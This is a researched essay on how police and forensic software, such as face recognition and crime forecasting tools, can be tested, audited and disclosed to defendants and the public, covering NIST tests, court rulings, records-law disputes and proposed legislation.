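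Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) explains that developers submit the trained model to NIST as part of a "black-box recognition engine". NIST first runs the software on a few sample images and checks that the output is identical to the developer's. It then measures speed and accuracy on its own collections of photographs. The software may not contact an outside server or learn from the test pictures. Developers can normally submit only once every four months, partly to prevent them from repeatedly adjusting their software to suit the test.

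NIST reports two kinds of error for one-to-many searches:

- The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to find them.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return somebody anyway.

ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) describes results in which an NEC algorithm had a false negative rate of 0.15%, meaning it missed about 15 people in every 10,000 searches for someone in the gallery, with false positives held to a fixed rate. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. The press release gives no error rate for those searches. According to Singal's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race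 is tightening* (2026), first place also means less than it used to because the gaps between vendors are narrowing.

NIST has therefore shown that an outsider can measure a program's accuracy and compare it with its competitors' while its code, weights and training data remain unpublished. Such testing can also reveal problems that vendors would rather not publicize. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that accuracy still differs between demographic groups in the one-to-one test.

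### Why a good score may not carry over

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates mostly to excellent mugshots, for which people cooperated and an attendant was present. Surveillance stills are often much worse. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, cites earlier research in which even leading systems were significantly less accurate on images with few pixels between the eyes.

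Singal's *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (2026) reports that in tests by NIST and others, low image quality scores did not always predict matching failures. A defence expert therefore cannot dismiss a search just because the photograph looks bad, and somebody has to test the software on similar photographs to find out how reliable it is.

The match threshold, the lowest similarity score at which the software will report a candidate, can affect the result of a face recognition search as much as the photograph does. NIST treats a search with a threshold above zero as identification and one with a threshold of zero as investigation. At zero, the software returns its closest candidates however weak the resemblance, so a defendant can't judge the reliability of that search from a low false positive rate measured at a high threshold.

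Michael King told the New Jersey Supreme Court in *Miles* that police may search with a low threshold, and that similarity scores depend on each system's algorithm. A score of 0.9 from one vendor's software may therefore mean quite a different thing from a 0.9 from another's.

The version NIST tests may also differ from the one police use. Developers can submit software that is not on sale or in use anywhere, so a vendor can advertise a score from an algorithm that its police customers do not have. NIST also concentrates on each developer's two newest submissions and may not run older ones on new collections of photographs. Police in the *Miles* case ran NEC's software in 2021, so the 0.15% error rate reported three years later may not apply to that search.

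NIST's figures also don't cover the analyst's decision about whom, if anyone, to choose from the candidate list. *Peepers & Pixels* notes that few researchers have systematically studied how low resolution affects human judgement, and that none have clearly defined the resolution at which it becomes unreliable. Police may therefore still often arrest the wrong person even if the software does well in a test.

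### An audit of Britain's police database

An independent test can avoid some of these problems by using the police's own settings. Britain's National Physical Laboratory did this with the face search tool in the Police National Database, which holds custody photographs from forces across the country. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. At a lower threshold setting, the laboratory measured these false positive identification rates:

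| People searched for | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

Among people who were not in the database, a search for a Black person was about 140 times as likely to return a false candidate as a search for a white person. The laboratory found this by running the software and counting mistakes. Reading the source code would probably not have revealed it, and no single defendant could have run enough searches to measure it.

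Police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year. According to The Guardian, an earlier review by the laboratory warned them in September 2024, and they raised the threshold to reduce the bias. They reversed the decision the following month because forces complained about getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%, and some of the lost matches may have been correct. But people whom the police investigated after the reversal had no way to know that the police were using a setting their own leaders had tried to abandon.

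The audit shows that independent testing can find serious problems while the vendor's methods stay secret. It also shows that testing protects defendants only if somebody publishes the results and the police act on them.

### Testing the tool on the facts of one case

Abebe and colleagues imagine a DNA program that is right about 99% of samples and always wrong about the other 1%. Its high average accuracy doesn't help a defendant whose sample is in the 1%. Real tools can have similar weak spots. For example, a gunshot detector may work well on a quiet street but badly near traffic, fireworks or building work.

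Their solution, robust adversarial testing, is to let the defence look for realistic conditions, close to those of the case, in which the tool fails. They define it like this:

A passes if check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F

A is the tool, Q is one type of test case, F is the set of types that the defence has chosen, and "check" is a pass mark, such as an error rate below 1%. The tool must pass on every type, so good results on easy samples cannot make up for bad results on hard ones. The defence carries out the test in three steps:

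1. It gathers samples whose true answers are known. For DNA software, these could come from existing validation studies and from a public collection called PROVEDIt, which includes several hundred mixtures from two, three or four people.
2. It picks out the samples that resemble the evidence. If the crime-scene sample contained 100 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram), the defence might use samples containing 95 to 105. It can match on several features at once.
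3. It chooses what to measure and how good the result must be. One possible measure is how often the program wrongly includes somebody who did not contribute.

Abebe and colleagues give the example of a two-person mixture containing 100 to 200 picograms of DNA, in which one person probably contributed two to four times as much as the other. The defence could test the program separately on two-person mixtures with the same amount of DNA, on those analysed with equipment from the same manufacturer, and on those with the same ratio between contributors. If the program failed any of these tests, a judge would have a reason to doubt its result in the case, whatever its average performance.

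Matching on more features makes the test more relevant, but leaves fewer samples. Suppose the defence has 500 mixtures and each feature matches one in five. Matching on three unrelated features would leave about four:

500 × (1/5)³ = 4

Four samples are far too few to estimate an error rate. Under Abebe and colleagues' definition, the tool fails because nobody has shown that it works on such samples. The rule is reasonable when the vendor could have done the tests, but a defence lawyer could use it to make any tool fail by adding more and more features to the description of the sample.

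Testing many groups can also make a sound tool look bad by chance. Suppose a tool's true error rate is 1%, and the defence fails it if it makes four or more mistakes in 100 samples. The chance of this is about 1.8% in one group, but about 31% in at least one of 20 separate groups (1 − 0.9816^20). A judge could deal with both problems by having the defence choose the groups and the pass mark before seeing any results. Abebe and colleagues accept that the two sides may disagree about what is relevant, but they do not say how a judge should settle the disagreement.

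The defence can do all of this without source code, but it needs a working copy of the program, permission to run it on samples from outside the case, test data and somebody who understands the results. STRmix's licence for defence experts allows only data from the case, which would prevent the test. To reduce the cost, Abebe and colleagues suggest that academics build testing tools and sample collections that lawyers could use in many cases.

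The method would also work for face recognition. In a case like *Miles*, an expert could collect profile pictures of known men with similar hair and lighting, run them through the same software with the same settings, and count how often it ranked the wrong man first.

### How much access does an auditor need?

NIST and the defence expert in Abebe and colleagues' proposal both work with a finished program. An auditor may get less than that or much more:

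| Access | What the auditor can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs to the vendor's computer and see the outputs | The vendor controls the program and may limit or watch the tests |
| Executable | Run as many tests as time and computing power allow, in private | Rare faults may never appear |
| Weights and code | Trace how the program reaches an answer and search systematically for inputs that make it fail | The vendor risks losing the whole product |
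| Full documentation | See the design choices, the sources of training data and the vendor's own test results | The auditor must rely on the vendor's records |

The table is not a strict ladder, because an auditor could have the documents without the weights.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need to do more than query a system. An auditor who sees only outputs can find that the system fails on the inputs tried, but will struggle to learn why or what else would make it fail. An auditor with access to the model's weights can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output, and so find failures much faster than by guessing. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information about how developers built and tested the system. They suggest protecting this information with secure facilities,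 controlled remote access and legal duties of confidentiality.

Arithmetic supports them on rare faults. If a program goes wrong on one input in 100,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 inputs at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen:

1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

The fault in the Alcotest breath-testing machine was of this type, because it appeared only when a driver gave a third breath sample.

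But Casper and colleagues were writing mainly about large, general-purpose AI systems, and a face search has a much narrower purpose. An expert who wants to know whether blur makes the software confuse two particular men can blur their photographs and run the search again. Knowing which weights caused the mistake might help the vendor fix it, but would add little to the defence's case.

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur reached a more flexible conclusion later the same year in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They argued that every auditor should have at least query access, and that any further access should depend on what the auditor is trying to establish.

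### Proving which program ran

An audit is of little use if the police ran a different version of the program from the one the auditor tested. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) explains how cryptography can solve this problem without revealing the program.

1. Before anyone uses the program, the vendor publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the program and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the program from the string, and the vendor cannot later pass off a different program as the one behind it.
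2. The police run the program on an input, such as a photograph, and get a result.
3. The vendor supplies a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation anyone can check, which shows that the committed program produces that result from that input, but reveals nothing else about the program.

If NIST had tested software with the same commitment, a defendant could confirm, without seeing any of the code, that the test applied to the version the police used.

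A zero-knowledge proof for a large neural network can take far more computing power than running the network. Often it would be enough for NIST to publish a hash of each program it tests, a short string calculated from the file. Changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so a police department could check that it has the tested version by comparing its own copy's hash with the published one. The same method could have helped the defence experts in *Ellis*, who could not tell whether the finished copy of TrueAllele came from the source code they had received. If it did, the vendor could have shown this by building the program again from that code in exactly the same way and getting the same hash.

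None of this shows that the program is right. New York's Forensic Statistical Tool silently dropped some of the DNA data and would have done so in the same way every time, so a proof that the committed program had produced the result would still have been valid. The proof also doesn't cover what happened before the program ran. If an officer had retouched the photograph, the proof would show only that the software had correctly processed the retouched version.

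Kroll and colleagues also discuss proving that a program obeys a rule, such as ignoring a certain piece of information. But somebody must first state the rule precisely enough for a computer to check. A requirement that the program find the right person can't be stated that precisely, because no formula defines who is in a photograph.

### Swapping one kind of access for another

Judges need some way to decide which of these options is enough in a particular case. In their 2026 study of AI litigation, Cen and colleagues propose a test in three parts:

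1. **Is there a gap that matters?** The judge compares what each side has. The request fails if the person asking could already prove the point, or could not prove it even with everything the vendor has.
2. **Is the request proportionate?** The judge divides the benefit of the requested access by the risk to the vendor. The result must be at least as high as for a baseline, which is the least access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim.
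3. **Is there a safer alternative?** The vendor may offer something else if it would be equally useful for proving the point and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk.

The test was designed mainly for civil claims, so it needs some adjustment for a criminal case, where a defendant only has to raise a reasonable doubt about the prosecution's claim and does not have to prove one. The sensible baseline in a face-match case is the least access needed to repeat the search that led police to the defendant.

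Suppose Tybear Miles wants to know why one search ranked him eighth and the other first. At the first step of the test, the judge would look at what Miles already has. If the records that the State must produce show that an officer used a different picture in each search, he may have his answer, and the test ends. If they do not, he lacks information that the vendors could probably provide. A request for source code might still fail at this step, because his own lawyer was not sure that it was relevant.

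At the second step, the judge would compare possible requests with the baseline. The scores in this table are invented, and a real judge would probably not use numbers at all:

| Access | Benefit to the defence | Risk to the vendor | Benefit ÷ risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: repeat the search on the vendor's computer | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| Unpublished error rates for edited photographs | 30 | 0.5 | 60 |
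| Source code and weights | 80 | 20 | 4 |

Miles would get the error rates and the repeated search, but not the code and weights. The code and weights would be the most useful items, but only slightly more useful than repeating the search, and disclosing them would be much riskier for the vendor.

The outcome depends heavily on how the judge measures benefit. Cen and colleagues define it as what the person asking would have to spend to get equivalent access in some other way. They define risk as the vendor's possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. Suppose a set of weights would cost V to recreate, and the vendor would lose about V if they leaked. If the chance of a leak is p, the ratio is:

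V ÷ (p × V) = 1/p

The value of the weights cancels out, leaving only the chance of a leak. On this measure, a judge could approve a request for very valuable weights that hardly helped the defence, as long as they were well guarded. Cen and colleagues give the example of a publisher suing a language model developer for copyright infringement. There they seem to ask instead how much each kind of access would add to the publisher's proof, which is the better measure for a criminal case too.

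At the third step, the vendor might offer to run the searches itself while a defence expert watched. This would be a fair substitute if the expert chose the photographs and settings. Cen and colleagues would also let a vendor accept an adverse inference, which means the judge or jury may assume the hidden information would have hurt the side withholding it. This would do little for Miles, because the prosecutors do not plan to use the search at trial.

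Testing may also be impossible if the vendors no longer have the versions of the software that police used for the 2021 searches. The database has probably changed as well, so the same photograph could now produce a different list even with the original software. Police could avoid both problems in future cases by keeping a copy of the program, or requiring the vendor to keep one, and recording what the database contained on the day of the search.

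### Who chooses the auditor, and who sees the results?

A vendor that pays for an audit can choose a friendly auditor, limit the questions and withhold a bad result. Abebe and colleagues report that some vendors forbid independent audits in their contracts. Others refuse research licences to academics while telling judges that scientists have peer-reviewed their products.

NIST avoids most of these problems. It is a public body, and developers do not pay to take part in its current face-in-video test, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024). Under the one-to-many agreement, it publishes every result once testing is complete. But the developer decides which algorithm to submit and when, and can withdraw without any public record before NIST receives the software. Since October 2026, new entrants to the one-to-many test have first had to reach a minimum accuracy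 in the one-to-one test, according to Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026). This is a sensible way to save NIST's time, but it could keep some of the weakest products out of the published one-to-many results. Police should therefore treat a missing score as a warning and not accept the vendor's own figures in its place.

Police forces and governments can commission audits too, as the Home Office did. They can insist on testing the version and settings they use. But they have already paid for the tool and may want to keep using it, so they have their own reasons to delay releasing bad results.

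Abebe and colleagues want public defenders to employ technical staff to test software for their clients. They point to the Digital Forensics Unit of the Legal Aid Society in New York City, where technologists and lawyers work together. These testers would not be neutral, and a judge should be as careful with their findings as with a vendor's. But neutral bodies usually measure how a tool performs overall, while a defence tester has a reason to keep looking for the conditions in which it fails. Abebe and colleagues think the courts need both neutral testing and testing by the defence.

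For general audits, the best arrangement would probably be for vendors to pay into a common fund and for a public agency to assign the auditors. The agency would publish the results by a fixed date, even if the vendor objected. This agency could be NIST, which a bill in Congress would put in charge of a testing programme for forensic software. The auditor could give the vendor a short time to fix a fault before it becomes public, but defendants in pending cases should hear about it immediately.

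### Can a general audit answer for one defendant?

A published error rate can tell a defendant how much to worry about a match, but only in combination with facts about the case. Take the 9.9% false positive rate for Black women in Britain's police database. Suppose the software finds 95% of the women who are in the database, and returns nobody else when it does. If half of the Black women whom police search for are in the database, about 91% of the searches that return somebody will have found the right person:

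(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.099) ≈ 91%

If only one in ten is in the database, the figure falls to about 52%:

(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.099) ≈ 52%

The software and its error rates are the same in both calculations. An auditor could estimate how often the person police are looking for is in the database, but that figure may be very different for shoplifters and murderers. In a particular case, the police may also have other evidence that the offender has been arrested before.

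Frascella, Kunkler and colleagues (2025), writing for civil liberties groups and defence lawyers in *Miles*, argue that every face search carries its own risk of error and that defendants need extensive disclosure to assess it. The photograph, the settings and the officer's choices do differ between searches, but this mainly supports disclosing the search records and letting an expert repeat the search. The source code is the same in every search that uses the same version, so an independent auditor could examine it once for everybody.

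A general audit can therefore replace some of the disclosure that defendants ask for. If an auditor with full access has examined the code, tested the program on difficult samples and published the results, a judge can reasonably expect a defendant to explain what the audit missed before ordering the vendor to hand over the code again. Without such an audit, the judge has much less reason to refuse disclosure. But no audit could explain the two results in Miles's case. To explain them, his expert would need the original photograph, the settings and, if it still exists, the software that the police used in 2021.

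## What can the public find out, as opposed to a defendant?

The right to a fair trial belongs only to the defendant, so a neighbour, journalist or city councillor needs other grounds for asking how police software works.

Most people affected by police software never become defendants. Police may add patrols to a street for months because of a crime forecast, and residents whom officers stop and release have no court case in which to ask how the program selected their street. Even defendants often plead guilty before anyone examines the software, as Francisco Arteaga did.

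Residents also pay for the software. Plainfield, New Jersey, was a customer of PredPol, a crime forecasting company later renamed Geolitica. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions for the city with crimes later reported there and found that fewer than half a per cent matched. Plainfield officials said they had never used the system to direct patrols. If so, the forecasts probably harmed nobody there and gave no defendant grounds to complain, but the city had still paid for them.

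Researchers can also find patterns that no single case would reveal. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a 38-city investigation with Gizmodo, found that PredPol tended to predict more crime in neighbourhoods with fewer White residents. This doesn't prove that the forecasts were wrong, because reported crime may have been higher there too, but it gave police a reason to re-examine the software. The deputy police chief of Elgin, Illinois, likened it to "policing bias-by-proxy", and his department has stopped using it.

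The reporters needed only PredPol's predictions, not its code, and found the predictions on an unsecured server. The Markup (2021) explains that few outsiders had tested such software before because vendors had not released their raw data. If a city published its old forecasts, outsiders could do this kind of study without relying on a security lapse.

The objections to disclosure are also stronger when the information goes to the public. A protective order cannot bind everyone, so publication permanently ends the trade secret, and offenders as well as journalists can read what is published. The case for public access is therefore strongest for product names, prices, policies, test results and old predictions, and weakest for the code and weights of a product that a company still sells.

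### Vendors' secrets under records laws

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies. Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information that a business has supplied. An agency can often withhold source code as a trade secret, so the meaning of "confidential" matters more for manuals, test results and prices.

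For decades, federal courts generally asked whether releasing such information would cause the business substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2019, after a South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked how much money individual shops received through the federal food stamp programme. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The justices did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

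A company that sells software to the FBI therefore no longer has to show that a rival would profit from the information, only that it keeps the information private and, perhaps, that the FBI promised to do the same. The company and the agency can arrange both between themselves. Justice Breyer, writing for three justices, objected and would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

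The majority's approach has some merit. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) notes that wider protection could make some companies more willing to give the government information. For example, a vendor might show an agency its unpublished error rates if it knew that competitors could not obtain them through a records request. The agency could then make a better choice, but the public would have to trust its judgment without seeing the error rates.

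Requesters may still be able to make an agency show that disclosure would cause some harm. In 2016 Congress amended the Act so that agencies may generally withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. The newspaper's request was too old for the amendment to apply. The federal Act also does not cover local police, who are subject to state records laws. Under New York's law, the test is still whether disclosure would cause "substantial injury" to a company's competitive position.

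### New York's crime forecasts

In June 2016 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked the New York Police Department (NYPD) for its records on crime forecasting. The request focused on software from Palantir, a data analysis company, because the city had paid it more than $2.5 million. The department refused to release anything, and the center sued that December. In April 2017, ten months after the request, the department revealed that it did not use Palantir to forecast crime, according to the Brennan Center. It had tested products from three other vendors, PredPol, Azavea and KeyStats, and then built its own.

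The center withdrew its request for the algorithm and code before the judge, Barbara Jaffe, made her decision. Supreme Court, New York County's *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept* (2017), which despite the court's name is a trial-level ruling, dealt with the main remaining records as follows:

| Record | Decision in December 2017 |
|---|---|
| Emails with the three vendors | Release, removing only social security and telephone numbers |
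| Past predictions | Release those more than six months old, without sensitive computer security details |
| Notes by Evan Levine, who developed the NYPD's program | Release |
| Results of the vendors' 45-day trial | Judge to read them in private first |
| Data fed into the program | Refused; the center must make a new request |

The NYPD had argued that disclosure would harm the vendors. Its witness, who had coordinated the trial, said that competition was fierce and that the companies had relied on nondisclosure agreements. Jaffe wanted facts, such as what the information had cost to develop and how easily a rival could duplicate it, but the witness supplied none. Jaffe held that the agreements did not prove competitive injury, and called the claim that disclosure would deter other vendors "fatally speculative". The agreements would have helped the police much more under the federal test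 that the Supreme Court adopted two years later.

The department also said that anyone who can program could combine its code with public databases to reproduce its forecasts. This is a reasonable objection to publishing code that police are still using, and the center avoided it by dropping its request for the code. Forecasts that are at least six months old are much less useful to a burglar.

Jaffe refused the Brennan Center's request for the input data on procedural grounds, because the center had not clearly asked for it until its final written argument, which gave the police no proper chance to respond. The center filed a new request for the data the following July (Brennan Center, 2018).

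The department released about 2,600 pages of records between November 2018 and April 2019, finishing nearly three years after the original request. The Brennan Center explains that the records include the variables each vendor used, which the companies had listed in a questionnaire before the trial.

They also include sales material that outsiders can now check. A slide from PredPol reports a 2015 test in Lewisham, London, in which the forecasts covered 1.2% of the land and had an overall "accuracy" of 6.6%. If this means that 6.6% of crimes happened inside the forecast areas, the software did 5.5 times as well as picking places at random (6.6 ÷ 1.2). Beating random selection is easy, because police already know that a shopping street has more thefts than a quiet park. A comparison with ordinary maps of recent crime would be more informative.

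Secrecy apparently counted against the vendors with the NYPD. Levine's notes list "black-box algorithms" as a weakness of commercial products, because the algorithms did not persuade commanding officers and the department could not adjust them. One customer's opinion does not refute the argument that vendors need secrecy to stay in business, but the NYPD, as the largest police department in the country, was an important customer.

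The lawsuit also revealed that the department had no privacy or use policy for its forecasting, according to The Intercept (2018). The NYPD says it does not use arrests or other enforcement data in its forecasts, but the Brennan Center reports that the department has been reluctant to produce documents confirming this. Because the NYPD had built the program itself, vendors no longer had a commercial objection to disclosure, but the department still wanted secrecy.

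### Prices and product names in the Pen-Link case

Vendors can also go to court to stop the police from releasing records. In October 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked the sheriff's office in San Joaquin County, California, about its dealings with Pen-Link, which sells surveillance software, and its subsidiary Cobwebs Technologies. The office sent EFF 40 pages, after blacking out product descriptions and prices at Pen-Link's request.

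Two weeks later Pen-Link sued the sheriff's office to keep that information hidden. In Pen-Link's *Verified Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief; Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2024), the company described it as confidential, proprietary and protected as a trade secret. EFF joined the case to oppose the company, and the two settled in July 2025. EFF's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) sets out what each side got:

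- **Released:** the purchase orders, apart from one contact's details, and the descriptions of nearly everything the company had sold or offered.
- **Still hidden:** the yearly unit price in one quotation, the prices of six optional services that the sheriff had not bought, some subscription levels and quantities, and the names and contact details of Pen-Link's staff.

Trujillo and Lipton (2025), in *Victory! Pen-Link's Police Tools Are Not Secret*, report that the sheriff paid $180,000 for a two-year subscription to Tangles, a tool for monitoring online activity. The price quote lists Webloc, which other documents say provides vast amounts of location data, among the tool's sources. The sheriff turned down extras such as AI image processing.

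Taxpayers lost little from the remaining redactions. They can work out that the subscription cost an average of $90,000 a year, and they did not pay for the optional services. The prices of those services might be useful to a competitor preparing a bid.

Pen-Link's reasons for secrecy were only partly about competitors. According to EFF, the company argued that governments relied on it to "keep their data analysis capabilities private" and might stop buying some services if the public knew about them. Police may well want that privacy, but this does not make a product's name a trade secret. A sheriff who believes that naming a tool would help offenders should make that argument directly. EFF also noted that the products and their prices had already appeared in earlier records releases, trademark applications and government websites.

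The settlement is less useful to others than a ruling would have been, because no judge decided whether the names and prices were trade secrets, so another vendor can make the same claim. Pen-Link paid $15,000 towards EFF's costs, but EFF says the case would have cost it tens of thousands of dollars if it had no lawyers on staff. A local reporter might have given up as soon as the company sued. The settlement also covers only purchase orders and quotations, so the public cannot tell from it how accurate Tangles is or whom the sheriff has used it to monitor.

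### A Spanish ruling on source code

Neither of the American disputes led to the release of source code. In Spain, the civic group Civio sued for the source code of BOSCO, a government program that electricity companies use to check whether customers qualify for a discount for vulnerable consumers. BOSCO gives customers no reason when it finds them ineligible. In 2019, Spain's transparency council ordered the release of the technical specification and test results but refused to release the code, and two lower courts agreed.

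Spain's Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in September 2025, in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), and ordered the government to give Civio the code. The judges thought a description of how BOSCO was supposed to work was not enough, because Civio needed to compare the program's actual instructions with the legal rules for the discount.

The government had cited intellectual property and security as reasons to withhold the code. The judges replied that intellectual property law mainly rewards creators and helps them recover their investment, which matters much less when the state has written a program to carry out a public duty. Government experts had said that revealing source code makes any program's weaknesses more serious. The judges acknowledged this risk but noted that the same argument applied to every program and would keep all public code secret. They added that outside readers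 may find weaknesses that officials can then fix, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* calls the ruling a key precedent for access to automated systems in public administration. The ruling would be harder to apply to most police software. The Spanish state owned BOSCO, so no company risked losing a product. A police force that licenses face recognition software does not own the code and may not have a copy of it.

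BOSCO is also not a policing tool. Its rules come from published law, so reading the code gives a dishonest applicant little help, whereas the code of a crime forecasting program might help a burglar avoid patrols. Readers can also check BOSCO's code against the law, which they couldn't do with a face comparison program because no law sets out how a neural network should compare two faces. The ruling would best fit a program that a police force wrote itself to apply published rules, such as one that decides who qualifies for a firearms licence.

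The judges did not require the government to publish BOSCO's code. They suggested that officials could limit the risk by making Civio promise to keep the code confidential or use it only for agreed purposes. Police could use a similar arrangement for commercial software, with the vendor's consent. A university or civic group could examine the code in confidence, choose its own questions and publish what it found.

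### What police can demand as buyers

A records request usually comes after police have bought a tool. A city has more influence before the purchase, when the vendor still wants the sale. It could require the vendor to allow publication of the product's name, price and test results, and to notify the city when a new version might change those results. It could also refuse terms that give the vendor control over what the public learns. Pen-Link had cited terms of service that purported to stop agencies from revealing, without the company's consent, that they used its technology. EFF argues that such terms cannot override the public's right to know and that governments should not agree to them.

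A vendor may prefer to lose a sale to a small police department rather than change its contract. Departments could strengthen their bargaining position by buying together or through a statewide contract, since a vendor would find it harder to turn down a hundred customers than one.

Police can also choose software whose code is already public. A DNA laboratory could use EuroForMix, though its history shows that people can miss faults in published code. OpenALPR, which reads number plates, began as an open-source project. Its present owner, Rekor, advertises plate recognition to law enforcement in *Automatic license plate recognition made easy*. A company can therefore publish code and still have something to sell, but buyers should check that the version they get is the one outsiders can read.

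Some police software never comes before elected officials. In New Orleans, police worked with Palantir for six years on software meant to identify people likely to commit or suffer violence. The public and key members of the city council did not know about it until The Verge reported it in 2018, according to *New Orleans ends its Palantir predictive policing program*. Palantir had provided the software for free, so the council had no large expense to question.

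Local surveillance ordinances are designed to prevent this. They typically require police to publish a policy on how they will use a tool and to get the council's approval before acquiring it. Oakland, California, passed one in 2018 that applies even when the city pays nothing. It also bars the city from signing nondisclosure agreements that conflict with the ordinance, which would rule out terms like Pen-Link's.

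New York City's 2020 law, the POST Act, is weaker because it requires the NYPD to publish a policy for each surveillance technology but does not let the council reject the technology. In 2022 the city's inspector general for the police criticised the department for covering several tools with one policy and for wording its policies too generally. Ordinances like these seldom give anyone source code or training data. They are more useful as a way for residents to learn that a tool exists and what the police may do with it, which people in New York and New Orleans had been unable to find out.

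### What happened when a vendor published its code

In 2017 CivicScape, a crime forecasting start-up, put its code on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Anne Milgram, a former New Jersey attorney general who chaired the company's board, said it did not want to build an algorithm "behind closed doors" and ask people to trust it, according to Government Technology's *Predictive Policing Startup Publishes Code Online, Seeks to Address Bias*. Ezekiel Edwards of the American Civil Liberties Union praised the openness but was not convinced that CivicScape's forecasts would be any fairer than other vendors'.

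CivicScape got favourable press for about a year and had users in nine cities by 2017. Ciston, Mann and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Open-Source Fix Predictive Policing?* that it then largely disappeared from public view, though police in Camden, New Jersey, went on using it. They do not suggest that a rival copied the code or that publication caused the decline, and one start-up is too little evidence to show whether openness is bad for business. The company could not have taken the code back in any case, since another GitHub user's copy of the files is still online.

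Ciston and colleagues examined part of CivicScape's code eight years after its release. The company had left out the crime records, so outsiders could not reproduce a real forecast. But the researchers could see some of the program's other inputs, including calls to Philadelphia's 311 line, where residents report problems such as broken street lamps and abandoned cars. Someone who reports a broken lamp may only want it repaired, and might object if the complaint helped bring more police patrols to the street. If residents are told about this use of their calls, they can debate whether it is good policy without knowing how to program.

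The published material also raises a question about CivicScape's risk scores. Because crime is rare, the company trained its models on data in which crimes made up half of the examples. This is a common technique, but it inflates the scores unless somebody corrects them afterwards. Suppose a crime really happens in 1% of the places and hours that the program considers. The real odds are then 1 to 99, but the odds in the training data are even, so an uncorrected score exaggerates the odds 99 times. A score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, would mean a real risk of about 8%:

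real odds = 9 ÷ 99 = 1/11

real risk = 1 ÷ (1 + 11) ≈ 8%

The correction would not change which places ranked highest, but an officer who took the 90% literally would greatly overestimate the danger. Anyone who has read about the method can ask the police whether officers saw corrected scores. To find out how often the forecasts came true, that reader would also need the crime records that CivicScape left out.

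## What do laws on disclosure require, and what would new ones add?

Tybear Miles got an order for his search records only after an appeal to New Jersey's highest court. Under the state's case-by-case rule, he must go back to a judge if he still wants the source code. A legislature could settle such questions in advance for every defendant.

Few lawmakers have tried to require disclosure. Idaho opened the records behind the scoring tools that judges consult when they set bail. The European Union gave regulators access to high-risk AI systems. Members of the US Congress proposed a bill on forensic software, but it never passed. A committee of federal judges and lawyers has drafted a rule of evidence for AI output. Some states require police to disclose when they have used AI.

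| Law or proposal | What it opens | To whom | Protection for secrets | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act (US bill, lapsed) | Source code, executable, record of changes; test results | Defendants; the public for test results | No trade-secret privilege; protective orders still possible | Courts exclude untested software |
| Idaho's law on bail tools (2019) | Records used to build and validate the tool; the defendant's own score | The public; parties to the case | None | None stated |
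| EU AI Act (2024) | Documentation and training data; source code as a last resort | Regulators | Regulators must keep secrets | Fines, or removal from the market |
| Draft Federal Rule 707 (under study) | Whatever shows that the output is reliable | The judge and the other side | No special rule | The judge excludes the output |
| Maryland's face recognition law (2024) | The system's name, the databases searched, results that led to the defendant | Defendants | None needed | Ordinary discovery penalties |
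| California's law on AI-written reports (2025) | The program's name; police must keep the first draft | Anyone who reads the report | None needed | None stated |

### The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act

Democratic Representatives Mark Takano and Dwight Evans announced versions of the bill in *Reps. Takano and Evans Reintroduce the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act* (2021) and the Office of Rep. Mark Takano's *Black Box Algorithms’ Use in Criminal Justice System Tackled by Bill Reintroduced* (2024). In the 2024 announcement, they argued that judges consistently side with developers and that a company's secrets should never outweigh a defendant's right to due process. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Legal Aid Society endorsed the bill.

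The 2024 bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and nobody appears to have reintroduced it. The civil liberties section of Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, lists many bills on deepfakes and none on forensic software, though the law firm does not try to list every bill. The 2024 bill is still worth reading closely because it is the most complete attempt at a disclosure law for police software. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, keeps the text as *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* (2024).

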